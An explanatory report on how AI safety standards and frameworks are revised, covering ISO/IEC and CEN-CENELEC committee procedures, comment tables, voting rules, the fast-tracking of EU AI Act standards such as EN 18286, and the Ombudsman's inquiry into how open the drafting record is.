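# How AI safety standards and frameworks are revised, and how much of the record is public

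## What does it mean for a revision process to be transparent?

AI safety standards and frameworks set out how organisations should assess and control the risks of AI systems. They cover matters such as testing before release, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. Standards committees, government agencies and AI companies write them, and have to revise them because the technology changes and early drafts contain mistakes.

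Typically, the owner of a document circulates a draft, and reviewers send in comments (written objections, questions or proposed changes). Someone then decides what to do with each comment, and a new text comes out. The recorded decision on a comment (accepted, accepted in part or rejected) is called its disposition. A revision process is transparent to the extent that outsiders can see these steps and the reasons for them. How much they can see varies widely, partly because three different kinds of document go by similar names.

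### Three kinds of document

Formal standards come from recognised standards bodies. The main international bodies for AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). CEN and CENELEC do the equivalent work in Europe, alongside ETSI, which handles telecommunications. Experts from industry, universities, public authorities and civil society write the text, and they usually join through the standards body that represents their country. They aim for consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, but not necessarily unanimity.

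No single participant can change a formal standard. Where the European Commission has requested a standard, *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) allows only representatives of the national standards bodies to decide whether to adopt, revise or withdraw it. The regulation also defines a standard as a specification with which compliance is "not compulsory". ISO/IEC (2021) add, in their rules for drafters, that a standard imposes no obligations by itself, but a law or contract that refers to it can make compliance compulsory.

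Public agencies, or experts they convene, write government frameworks and codes. The agency usually invites comments and makes the final decision. The best-known American example, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots), and the European Commission endorsed it. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, imposes binding duties on companies, which can choose to sign the code to show how they meet them.

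A company safety framework sets out how an AI developer will assess its own models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. The company writes the framework and can change it whenever it likes, with as much or as little consultation as it chooses. Usually only the company's own promise binds it to follow the framework, but legislators have begun to change that. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and comply with it.

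### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards are not compulsory, but they carry legal weight. They are European standards made at the Commission's request to support an EU law. After a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that authorities who believe otherwise have to prove it. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, stress that the presumption comes from the citation, not the standard itself, and that the company must still obey the law. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*,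 a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, also makes the presumption conditional on publication in the Official Journal. Codes of practice do not carry the presumption.

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing them. An annex to each standard will map its clauses to the articles of the Act. Bisconti and Galisai point out that without such a standard, every company would have to devise its own proof of compliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gave the late preparation of standards as one reason why compliance had been more burdensome than expected.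 The committee's wording may therefore determine what the law requires in practice, and changing a single verb can matter as much as an amendment in parliament.

### The six parts of the record

The record of a revision has six parts. The owner of the document can publish or withhold each of them separately.

- The draft: the text that reviewers saw, as opposed to the one that the body finally adopted.
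- The comments, with or without the names of the people who sent them.
- The dispositions, one for each comment.
- The reasons given for those dispositions.
- The identity and interests of those who decide. This includes their employers and whoever pays for their time.
- The version history: earlier versions with their dates, and ideally a redline, which is a copy that marks every addition and deletion. A changelog, the owner's own list of what changed, is a weaker substitute, since the owner chooses what to put on it.

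European law shows how a process can be open on some of these and closed on others. The 2012 European Union regulation requires each standards body to publish a work programme at least once a year, listing the subject and stage of every standard in preparation. National bodies must give interested parties access to draft national standards so that they can comment. When another standards body or the Commission comments on a draft, the standards body responsible must reply within three months and take due account of the comments. That provision doesn't entitle other commenters, such as a hospital, to a reply. The two articles on transparency also don't require anyone to publish the comments, the dispositions or the reasons.

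Even the finished text may be less accessible than the draft. The regulation suggests that national bodies give small firms free access to drafts, but special rates and free abstracts for finished standards. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) explains that standards bodies fund much of their work by selling standards. It also reports that the European Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, and that ISO and IEC then brought their own court action.

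In October 2026 the Commission proposed to write free access to standards into law. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, dedicated repositories would hold the standards developed under EU law, and standards bodies would face new transparency and accountability requirements. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports that the proposal also includes binding deadlines and real-time monitoring on a digital platform. Parliament and the Council still have to approve it. A repository of finished standards would give everyone access to the final text, and a platform that tracks deadlines would show how far a draft had progressed, but neither would show the comments on a draft or why its wording had changed.

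A revision process can also be transparent in some respects and not others. ISO/IEC issued the 2021 edition of their drafting rules as a redline, which lets readers follow the rewording line by line but doesn't show who asked for a change or which requests failed. A company could instead publish a long explanation of why it changed its safety framework but remove the previous version from its website. Readers would then have the reasons but couldn't check whether they covered every change.

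### An invented example: "should" or "shall"

In an invented example, a committee is drafting a standard for AI systems in hospitals. One clause reads, "Before release, the provider should have the system tested by people who did not develop it." A reviewer from a hospital asks the committee to replace "should" with "shall", arguing that developers overlook faults in their own work. The committee refuses, and the clause goes into the final standard unchanged.

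Under ISO/IEC rules, "shall" marks a requirement that a company must meet to claim conformity with the standard. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course that the drafters think particularly suitable without ruling out others. European drafters use the verbs in the same way. A provider whose developers test their own system could not claim conformity if the standard used "shall", but could if it used "should". In the second case, if the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, the presumption of conformity may follow.

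Content written with the softer verb can still have legal consequences. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in *KANBrief 2/15*, a German newsletter on standards and occupational safety, warn that after an accident or dispute a judge may still conclude that a company knew such content and ought to have followed it. They therefore advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary, and often to leave the matter out if it is not.

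An outsider can learn more about the refusal when the committee publishes more. Each row of the table adds one item to those above it.

| What the committee publishes | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|
| The final text | Independent testing is a recommendation. Nothing indicates that anyone wanted more. |
| The earlier draft and a redline | The clause did not change between draft and final text. |
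| The comments | A hospital reviewer asked for "shall" and gave an argument. The committee may have weighed the request or missed it. |
| The dispositions | The committee considered the request and rejected it. |
| The reasons | The committee rejected it because "nobody can verify objectively whether a tester is independent". |
| The names and interests of those who decided | The editor who proposed the rejection works for a company whose developers test their own systems. |

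A redline shows the changes made in response to accepted comments but leaves no trace of the rejected ones. Someone who studies only the successive versions of a document therefore can't distinguish a clause that ten reviewers unsuccessfully opposed from one that nobody questioned.

A published reason gives the outsider something to answer. The invented reason is based on a real rule. ISO/IEC allow only requirements that someone can objectively verify, and they forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong". The hospital reviewer could reply that staff lists and test records would show who had done the testing. She could also propose a tighter wording at the next revision, such as "by people who wrote none of its code". A bare "rejected" would have left her guessing whether the committee objected to the cost, the wording or the idea. How much a reason helps depends on its quality, and an entry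 such as "The committee prefers the existing text" fills the column in the record without explaining the decision.

Readers who know the editor's name and employer can ask whether an interest influenced the decision, but they can't settle the question from those details alone. An editor from a company that builds such systems may favour "should" because it suits her employer, or because she has learned from long experience of testing that independence is hard to define. The published reason may also not be the one that persuaded the committee. Members may have been short of time, or may have traded this clause for another. A full record contains only what the committee was willing to write down, though that is still much more than the final text contains.

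### Transparency, participation and influence

Discussions of "open" standards often conflate transparency, participation and influence. Transparency concerns what people can see, participation concerns who may speak, and influence concerns whose comments change the text. The hospital reviewer participated, but her comment changed nothing. Whether anyone outside the committee can find that out is a question of transparency.

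The law separates transparency from participation, at least on paper. In the European Union regulation of 2012, the articles on transparency cover work programmes and drafts. A separate article requires the European standards bodies to encourage participation by small firms, consumer organisations, and environmental and social groups, from the proposal of new work to the revision of existing standards. A World Trade Organization committee made a similar distinction in the six principles for international standards it agreed in 2000. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* lists transparency and openness as separate principles. *世界贸易组织(WTO)对标准化有哪些要求?*, from the Chinese standards committee SAC/TC 265, reprints the wording. Transparency there means easy access to information about current work, proposals and results, plus adequate time for written comments, while the entry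 on openness begins with membership of the standards body. The WTO therefore counts the chance to comment as part of transparency, although strictly speaking it is a form of participation.

Influence over standards is harder to legislate for. Lewis and colleagues say that most participants in standards work come from large multinational companies, which can afford teams of experienced experts, while charities, small firms and academics struggle to keep contributing effectively. They see a risk that the standards for the AI Act will favour the companies the Act is supposed to regulate. Adopting international standards could further reduce the influence of the weaker European participants, because experts from all over the world write those standards. The concern is plausible, but it rests on earlier legal scholarship about who attends and who has resources, rather than on a count of whose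 comments succeeded.

People can also influence a standard outside the comment process. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as counsellors and observers. They do not draft and, under the 2012 regulation, have no vote on adoption. But as the Commission explains, it later decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal, so a committee that wants the citation has good reason to listen to them. Whoever writes the first draft also has influence, because every later comment is a request to change that draft.

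To measure commenters' influence on a revision, a researcher would need at least each comment, the name of whoever submitted it, and the decision made on it. Even then, simply counting accepted comments could mislead. A company that gets forty grammar corrections accepted has changed the standard less than a hospital that gets one "should" changed to "shall", which turns a recommendation into a requirement.

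## How does a standards committee revise a draft and answer comments?

Standards committees record who sent each formal comment and what they decided to do about it. They fill in a table with a set format at several stages before a standard is published.

Two committees do most of this work for AI. SC 42, a subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology (JTC 1), writes international standards, and JTC 21 writes the European ones, including those for the AI Act. According to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was developing another 48, while JTC 21 had published 18 and was developing 35.

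SC 42 follows the ISO/IEC Directives, whose first part sets out procedure. Until recently, it also had to follow a JTC 1 supplement. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) announced that a single edition would replace the main text and all the supplements on 5 October 2026.

### From proposal to published standard

An international standard goes through these stages:

1. **Proposal.** The committee's participating members vote on whether to start. These are national standards bodies that have undertaken to vote and take part in the work. In early 2026, for example, SC 42's members were voting on a proposed standard for teams of humans and machines.
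2. **Working draft.** A working group of experts writes the text, and a project editor keeps it in order.
3. **Committee draft.** National bodies send comments, and the working group revises the text, sometimes more than once.
4. **Enquiry.** The text becomes a Draft International Standard. National bodies vote on it and comment, usually for about three months.
5. **Final vote.** National bodies vote on a final draft. At this point they can accept or reject the text, but it is too late to negotiate its technical content.
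6. **Publication and review.** ISO has traditionally reviewed each standard at least every five years, when members choose to confirm, revise or withdraw it.

According to slides from JISC/JSA (2026), Japan's standards committee and standards association, ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the enquiry within 30 months or the final vote within 36 months. A committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. The final vote lasts six weeks.

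A committee can also amend a standard between reviews. SC 42 has drafted amendments to two of its basic standards to cover generative AI, and it plans more on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

JTC 21 follows much the same order, but anyone in a member country can comment during its enquiry through the national standards body, without belonging to that body. The last vote is the Formal Vote. For standards that support the AI Act, the European Commission also assesses the draft before the enquiry begins, to check whether the text could become a harmonised standard.

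The two committees sometimes share a draft. For example, SC 42 leads work on a standard for logging (the automatic recording of events in an AI system), and JTC 21 handles it in parallel. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) traces the draft's progress. ISO registered the draft on 17 September 2025, allowed two months for translation and scheduled the vote to open on 18 November. The enquiry closed on 10 February 2026, but the standard was still unfinished in July.

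### The comment table

ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC have long used the same comment template, with one row for each comment. The table below shows how the hospital reviewer from the invented example might have filled in her row, assuming she works in the Netherlands.

| Column | What it contains | The hospital's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Member body | A code for the country or organisation that sent the comment | NL |
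| Line number | The line of the draft | 212 |
| Clause | The clause or subclause | 7.3 |
| Paragraph, figure or table | The exact place within the clause | Paragraph 2 |
| Type of comment | General, technical or editorial | Technical |
| Comment | The objection and the argument for it | Developers overlook faults in their own work. |
| Proposed change | The exact wording that the commenter wants | Replace "should" with "shall". |
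| Observations of the secretariat | The committee's decision, and usually a reason | Not accepted. Nobody can verify objectively whether a tester is independent. |

The commenter fills in the first seven columns, and the committee records its decisions in the last. Despite that column's name, the project editor often drafts the entries, which the working group then accepts or changes. The secretariat merges the tables from all the national bodies and circulates the combined table to the committee, first with the last column blank and later with the decisions.

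"Technical" is the right label for the hospital's comment, even though it looks like a point of grammar. A committee should not leave the choice between "should" and "shall" to an editor tidying the language.

The last column holds the decision on the comment and any reasons the editor gives. The first column lists the Netherlands, not the hospital, so even committee members may not know who raised the point.

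The comment may also never reach the committee. In a European enquiry, the reviewer sends it to her national standards body, whose committee of experts decides what to forward as the country's position. JTC 21's secretariat has asked national bodies to filter comments more strictly. In slides included in the General Secretariat of the Council's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), it urges them to ensure that comments are of high quality and "reflect national consensus". Filtering saves the editor from hundreds of duplicate or contradictory requests. But if the Dutch experts disagree with the hospital, its comment will not appear in the European table.

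Committees increasingly handle comments online. ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 83* (2026), a bulletin from the board that manages ISO's technical work, reports 2,270 projects on its online drafting platform, or 47% of the active total. Members submit 81% of comments there directly and upload the other 19%. Exported comments now show each proposed change as a tracked edit, along with the status of the decision. BSI, Britain's national standards body, lets people who have difficulty submitting comments email a completed template instead.

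### How the committee settles comments

Comments go to a comment resolution meeting, often held online and sometimes spread over several days. The working group usually doesn't discuss every comment. The editor proposes a decision on each one beforehand, and experts who disagree can ask the group to look again. JTC 21 calls these reconsideration requests.

JTC 21's draft on competence requirements for AI ethicists shows the sequence. The public enquiry ended on 11 December 2025, and the draft was approved with comments. The editor published proposed decisions on 13 January 2026. Experts could send further contributions until 5 February and reconsideration requests until 10 February, and the group planned to discuss them all on 12 February. The standard had come out by July.

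The timetable can be much tighter. For a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, the editor's answers to comments went out in December 2025. Experts had until 4 January to object, over the Christmas holidays, and the group considered the objections on 7 and 9 January. ETUC reported in its December 2025 newsletter that JTC 21 had decided to set strict time limits on comment resolution.

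Under this method, the editor's first answer usually stands unless an expert notices it, decides it is wrong and requests reconsideration before the deadline. A company with several people on the committee can divide up the reading, but a table with hundreds of rows is a lot for a volunteer from a small charity to check in three weeks. Experts do use the procedure. The working group on risk management had to deal with more than 400 reconsideration requests on a single draft.

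A committee can settle a comment without unanimous agreement. The person running the meeting looks for general agreement and asks whether anyone still objects on an important point. If the hospital's national expert still wants "shall", she can say so, and her national body can later vote against the whole draft. That vote gives a national body some bargaining power over individual comments.

### Counting the votes

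Under ISO and IEC's established rule, a draft passes the enquiry vote if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The second count includes votes from national bodies that are not participating members. Both counts exclude abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical reasons.

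In August 2026, shortly before the new Directives took effect, ISO (2026) gave a shorter version, in which both the enquiry draft and the final draft need approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote. This matches the second test, since 75% in favour leaves 25% against.

Suppose 28 participating members vote on a draft, 20 for and 8 against, and nobody else votes. Approval is 20 ÷ 28, or 71.4%, which is above two-thirds. But 8 ÷ 28, or 28.6%, of the votes are negative, which is above a quarter, so the draft fails. It also fails under ISO's shorter version of the rule, because 71.4% is less than 75%.

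Small changes in who votes would reverse the result:

| Votes | Participating members in favour | Negative share of all votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 approve, 8 disapprove | 71.4% | 28.6% | Fails |
| Two of the eight abstain instead | 76.9% | 23.1% | Passes |
| All eight disapprove, but six other national bodies approve | 71.4% | 23.5% | Passes |

The second row would look the same if two of the eight had voted no without giving technical reasons. A national body that wants its no vote to count therefore has to give technical reasons in the comment table.

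Until 2026, when two ISO committees wrote a standard together, only the participating members of the committee in charge of the administration determined whether the draft passed. In June, ISO's management board decided to combine the memberships and give each country one vote. If the committee in charge has 30 participating members, the other has 20, and 12 countries belong to both, 38 countries now vote instead of 30.

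CEN and CENELEC also apply two tests, but they weigh countries differently. A draft needs enough national members in favour, and those members must represent enough people, so neither many small countries nor a few populous ones can approve one by themselves. CEN's 34 national members include the standards bodies of the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, so bodies from outside the EU vote on standards that support EU law.

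### What Article 4 requires

Article 4 of the 2012 regulation on standardisation requires standards bodies to reply within three months to comments from other standards bodies and the Commission. If those comments indicate that a national draft would harm the EU's internal market, the national body must also consult the European standards bodies and the Commission before adopting it.

In its *2025 Report to the European Commission*, CEN states that it replied to all the comments it received from the other European standards bodies, its own national members and the European institutions. It doesn't say how many comments there were, how many it accepted or how long the replies took, so an outsider can't check the claim.

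Hardly anyone seems to use the procedure for national drafts. CEN's members received a total of two requests for national drafts from others during the year. One draft was provided, and the other was not ready yet. Nobody commented on either, so no national body had to reply. This may partly be because so much standards work has moved to the European and international level. People do comment on standards there, and a single AI draft received more than a thousand comments in its European enquiry.

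Interested parties such as the hospital can comment on national drafts but have no right to a reply. Thirty-one of the 34 members now run an online platform for these comments.

CEN lets four European organisations, which represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms, submit a formal opinion on a draft during the enquiry or the final vote. The committee promises to respond, particularly if the opinion is unfavourable. CEN received 57 such opinions in 2025, of which 15 were unfavourable. The organisations have no vote, so an unfavourable opinion can't block a draft.

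### The decision to speed up the AI standards

By autumn 2025 the standards for the AI Act were far behind schedule. The Commission had asked for them by April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026, the same month the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply. JTC 21's secretariat expected to deliver its first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, which would have given companies little or no time to use them before the requirements applied.

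The secretariat said the delay occurred because the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts were new to drafting. Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise.

CEN and CENELEC's technical boards, which supervise their committees, responded with two decisions. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The freeze was to last until the committee had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards.

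The boards went further at their meeting of 14–16 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out the measures:

- A small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments".
- If a draft passed its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a Formal Vote. JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version, and would start preparing that version immediately after publication.

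CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. The Commission supported them and described the standards as "long-overdue" in CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

There is a reasonable case for the decision to skip the last vote. Without the standards, each company would have had to devise its own proof of compliance, and small firms would probably have found that hardest. A draft also needs broad support to pass its enquiry, and ISO's rules have already allowed drafts to skip the last vote if they need no technical changes after the enquiry.

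The October decision was unusual because it let a committee receive hundreds of technical objections, publish the draft unchanged and deal with the objections later. If the Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal, a company could rely on a clause that reviewers had already shown to be faulty. The hospital would eventually get an answer to its comment, but hospitals might spend years using systems built to the earlier text. CEN and CENELEC said when work on the next version would start, but not when it would finish.

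Having small drafting groups write the first complete text is faster and makes the text more coherent, but it also gives a few people the influence that comes with a first draft. The working groups could still comment, though late in the process and with a deadline approaching.

Some experts in JTC 21 objected. ETUC's November 2025 newsletter mentions their concerns without describing them, and says the committee's chair prepared an implementation plan to take them into account. The European Ombudswoman had opened an inquiry that summer into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness in AI standards.

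In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start date of the high-risk rules depend on the availability of standards and other support. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay weakened the argument for deferring comments to the next version, although companies still need time to put a standard into practice.

### What happened to prEN 18286

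The first test of the new arrangements was prEN 18286, a draft standard on quality management systems. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard, and "EN" a finished one.) It sets out how companies that provide AI systems should organise their work to meet the AI Act, including how they allocate responsibilities, keep documents and handle incidents.

The working group agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025. A public enquiry on it opened on 30 October and was due to run until 22 January 2026. CEN's catalogue entry from that stage, *prEN 18286*, forecast publication for January 2027.

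The draft failed because, as ETUC reported in February 2026, too few national members supported it and those members represented too little of the population. A few large countries can't have been solely responsible, because the draft also missed the target for the number of members. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments.

This contrasts sharply with the unanimous vote in October. The experts in a working group can all support a text that their national bodies then reject, because a national body also hears from people outside the group. That is a good argument for holding an enquiry with real consequences. ETUC's report doesn't break down the comments by subject or country, so it is less clear what the national bodies objected to.

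Because the draft did not pass, CEN and CENELEC could not publish it directly and leave the comments for the next version. Instead, the editor prepared a proposed answer to every comment, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London, from 2 to 6 March, to examine the reconsideration requests. Discussing all 1,288 comments over five eight-hour days would have left less than two minutes for each, so the group could examine the requests properly only if most of the editor's answers went unchallenged.

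DIN (2026), the German standards body, published the draft on 20 February and took public comments until 20 April. By then the European enquiry had closed and the London meeting was about to begin. A comment sent to DIN in April could still have influenced Germany's position in the Formal Vote, but not the enquiry. National consultations can also close before the European deadline, and ETUC's newsletter advises people to check the dates in their own country.

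The revised text then went to a Formal Vote, which closed on 11 June according to the standard's catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The entry doesn't show how many members voted for the text. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates the adoption to 12 July. By the end of July, CEN and CENELEC had announced the publication of EN 18286:2026 as the first standard to support the AI Act, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

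The standard came out about six months earlier than forecast, even though it had failed its enquiry and gone through a Formal Vote. About three months passed between the London meeting and the close of that vote. This is only one case, and other measures, such as faster administration and extra staff, may have helped. But it suggests that answering comments before publication need not add years to a project. The dates do not show how well the committee answered them.

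Publication did not settle the standard's legal effect. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) told British companies that the standard provided a presumption of conformity. That presumption depends on citation in the Official Journal, and the catalogue entry still listed the standard as "Not Harmonized" after the Formal Vote had closed.

### The other drafts

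None of the other main standards for the AI Act had come out by July 2026. Several had already missed the dates in JTC 21's calendar.

| Draft | Progress and plans reported between November 2025 and February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | The working group finished its draft in December and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. |
| Trustworthiness (prEN 18229) | JTC 21 planned enquiries on two parts for 23 January and 11 February. In February neither had begun. |
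| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | The Commission asked for a series of improvements, and the drafting team began a thorough rewrite. |
| Bias and datasets (prEN 18283 and 18284) | After a three-day workshop in January, the group aimed to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June. |
| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | JTC 21 relaunched the editorial team and hoped to begin the enquiry by February. |

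The structure of the trustworthiness standard also changed. In February, its first part covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. By July, Luxembourg's data sheet listed a separate part for each subject.

The Commission can have considerable influence on a standard before the public sees it. It reviewed the working draft of the cybersecurity standard and identified what had to change for it to qualify as a harmonised standard, and the team started redrafting. This early check may prevent a committee from spending months on a standard that the Commission would later refuse to cite. But it may also make the committee reluctant to accept public comments afterwards, since any substantial change could introduce problems into a text that the Commission has already found acceptable.

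## How much of the record behind European AI standards is public?

Outsiders can read a European AI standard in draft during its public enquiry, and again when it is finished. They can't read the comments on the draft, the committee's answers to them, its minutes or its membership list. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying in the EU, complained about this to the European Ombudsman in 2025. Her inquiry has revealed JTC 21's confidentiality rules in detail, as well as a legal dispute that no court has settled.

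### What outsiders can obtain

The account below comes mainly from the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, to which CEN and CENELEC added an annex. It also draws on the committee's comment procedure.

| Part of the record | Available to outsiders | Available to JTC 21's members |
|---|---|---|
| Draft text | The enquiry draft, through a national standards body | Working drafts as well |
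| Agendas and minutes | No | Yes |
| List of members | No | Names, and the national standards body that appointed each person, but not employers |
| Comments | No, though a newsletter sometimes reports how many there were | Yes |
| Dispositions and reasons | No | Yes |

The Commission's reply doesn't name comment tables. But these tables circulate only within the committee and the national standards bodies, so the rule on working documents appears to cover them.

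JTC 21 keeps its documents on an online platform that CEN and ISO own. Users need a personal login. At the Commission, only five officials in the unit that supervises the AI Act have one, along with some in other units and the Joint Research Centre. The platform also holds the results of a survey of members' backgrounds, which the committee's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The Commission quotes one finding, that more than half of the experts are independent or come from civil society, public authorities or universities, but outsiders can't check how many members answered.

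Outsiders depend heavily on the newsletter that ETUC coordinates, which reports dates, totals and the outcomes of meetings. It has about 500 subscribers and is free online. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), for example, promised a report on the committee's four-day plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025. The task group, which an ETUC representative chairs, reviews the contents, but ETUC warns readers not to treat them as anyone's official position.

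CEN and CENELEC count the newsletter, a website and a LinkedIn group as efforts "beyond what was customary for other standards". That seems fair, and these channels help people find out when they can comment. But the editors choose what to report, and readers have no minutes to check it against.

The Commission's assessment of the drafts is only partly public. In February 2025, about a dozen officials checked all the drafts against criteria that anyone can download. For instance, a standard has to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests have to be reproducible. The officials found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, how they fitted together, and their structure and scope. In its reply, the Commission didn't say which draft had which problem.

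The Commission was more forthcoming about ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems. It had considered whether this standard could cover the AI Act's rules on quality management, and decided that it couldn't, because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act, and their management systems have different aims. These reasons, which the Commission gave without revealing anyone's draft, help explain why JTC 21 wrote EN 18286.

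### The confidentiality rules

CEN and CENELEC publish their rules but keep most of their documents private. Under Section 10.5 of Part 2 of their Internal Regulations, working documents "should not be made available" to anyone except the organisations that take part in their work. CEN and CENELEC cite this sentence as their rule on confidentiality, although "should" would mark a recommendation in a standard. The rule applies equally to all working documents, from unfinished clauses to agendas.

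Under the copyright policy in Section 9, experts assign the right to exploit their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, for the benefit of the national standards bodies. Experts can still use their own contributions elsewhere, as long as this doesn't harm the exploitation of the joint work. The hospital reviewer in the invented example could therefore probably post her request for "shall" on the hospital's website, but she couldn't post the committee's answer, because she didn't write it and it is part of a working document. Copyright protects wording rather than facts, so it is a poor reason for withholding the number of rejected comments or the names of the organisations at a meeting.

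A code of conduct covers individuals, and participants are reminded of it at every meeting. They commit to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" when they use information that is not in the official minutes, unless the people concerned consent. Suppose the Dutch expert heard an editor from an AI company argue against "shall". She could tell the hospital about the argument, but she couldn't name the editor or the company without consent. This restriction would not apply if the minutes recorded the exchange, but the hospital can't see the minutes.

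Such a promise is reasonable because an engineer may speak more frankly about a weakness in her employer's systems if nobody will quote her by name. But it restrains individual participants, and CEN and CENELEC could ask members to agree to a public list without breaking the promise.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory first questioned the Commission on 19 December 2024, while finishing a report on AI standards. It claimed that JTC 21 had no minutes or list of participants, and asked whether this allowed proper democratic control. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, dated 8 January 2025, describes transparency as a key principle of standards work.

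Minutes and a list existed, but only participants had access to them. The Commission said it could not share the minutes with the public "for both personal data protection and copyright reasons", as quoted in the European Ombudsman's letter that later opened the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

The two sides met on 15 January 2025. On 12 May the group sent the Commission a paper by an outside lawyer and requested documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. It asked for the experts' affiliations, and the agendas and minutes of the working group responsible for risk and quality management.

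The group complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July, before the Commission had answered its document request, according to the European Ombudsman's case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025). The Commission replied on 28 August that the department in charge did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The group could have asked the Commission to review that answer, but did not.

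The Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the complaint concerned how the Commission supervises them. The group asked the Commission to:

- publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards;
- make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent;
- open the minutes and working documents of committees and working groups;
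- improve the balance of interests represented.

Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025 and sent the Commission 13 questions. She also asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produced or how. Anjinho wrote that this position seemed hard to reconcile with recent case law.

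The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it must monitor the drafting closely and assess the finished standards. But it maintained that the drafting itself was up to the standards organisations, and it defended their confidentiality.

In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying its role but wrote that "important issues remain to be addressed", particularly on transparency. She asked for a meeting before 16 June. Her staff wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness and how it would handle requests for documents about the drafting.

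On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, went further with a request to the Commission about the organisations that write the standards, announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She evidently believes that the Commission can influence how these organisations work, but she cannot force it to do so because the Ombudsman's findings are not binding.

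### What the Court has decided

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice are central to the dispute. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about building materials, the Court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law even though a private organisation had written it. It also held that the Commission must carry out "detailed monitoring" of the standards organisations' work. The Commission later moved its citations of standards from the Official Journal's communications series to its legislation series.

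In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the harmonised standards that the applicants had requested from the Commission. It reasoned that those standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the rule of law requires free access to the law.

Drawing on both rulings, Corporate Europe Observatory argues that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the principles of openness and transparency apply to them. It says the Commission has a duty to ensure that the process of making the standards also follows those principles, because the Commission plays a central role in it.

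The judgments clearly support the claim that a standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission has cited it. They give less support to a right to see how the committee wrote it. People need access to the law to find out what it requires, and the final text is enough for that. A provider can comply with a clause without knowing who opposed a stricter version.

The campaigners need a different argument for opening the minutes and comments, which is that the public should be able to hold the people who write the law to account. Anjinho gave this some support in her opening letter, where she pointed out that CEN and CENELEC have to make both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk systems should protect safety and fundamental rights. If the choice between "should" and "shall" is partly political, the public has a legitimate interest in the arguments on each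 side.

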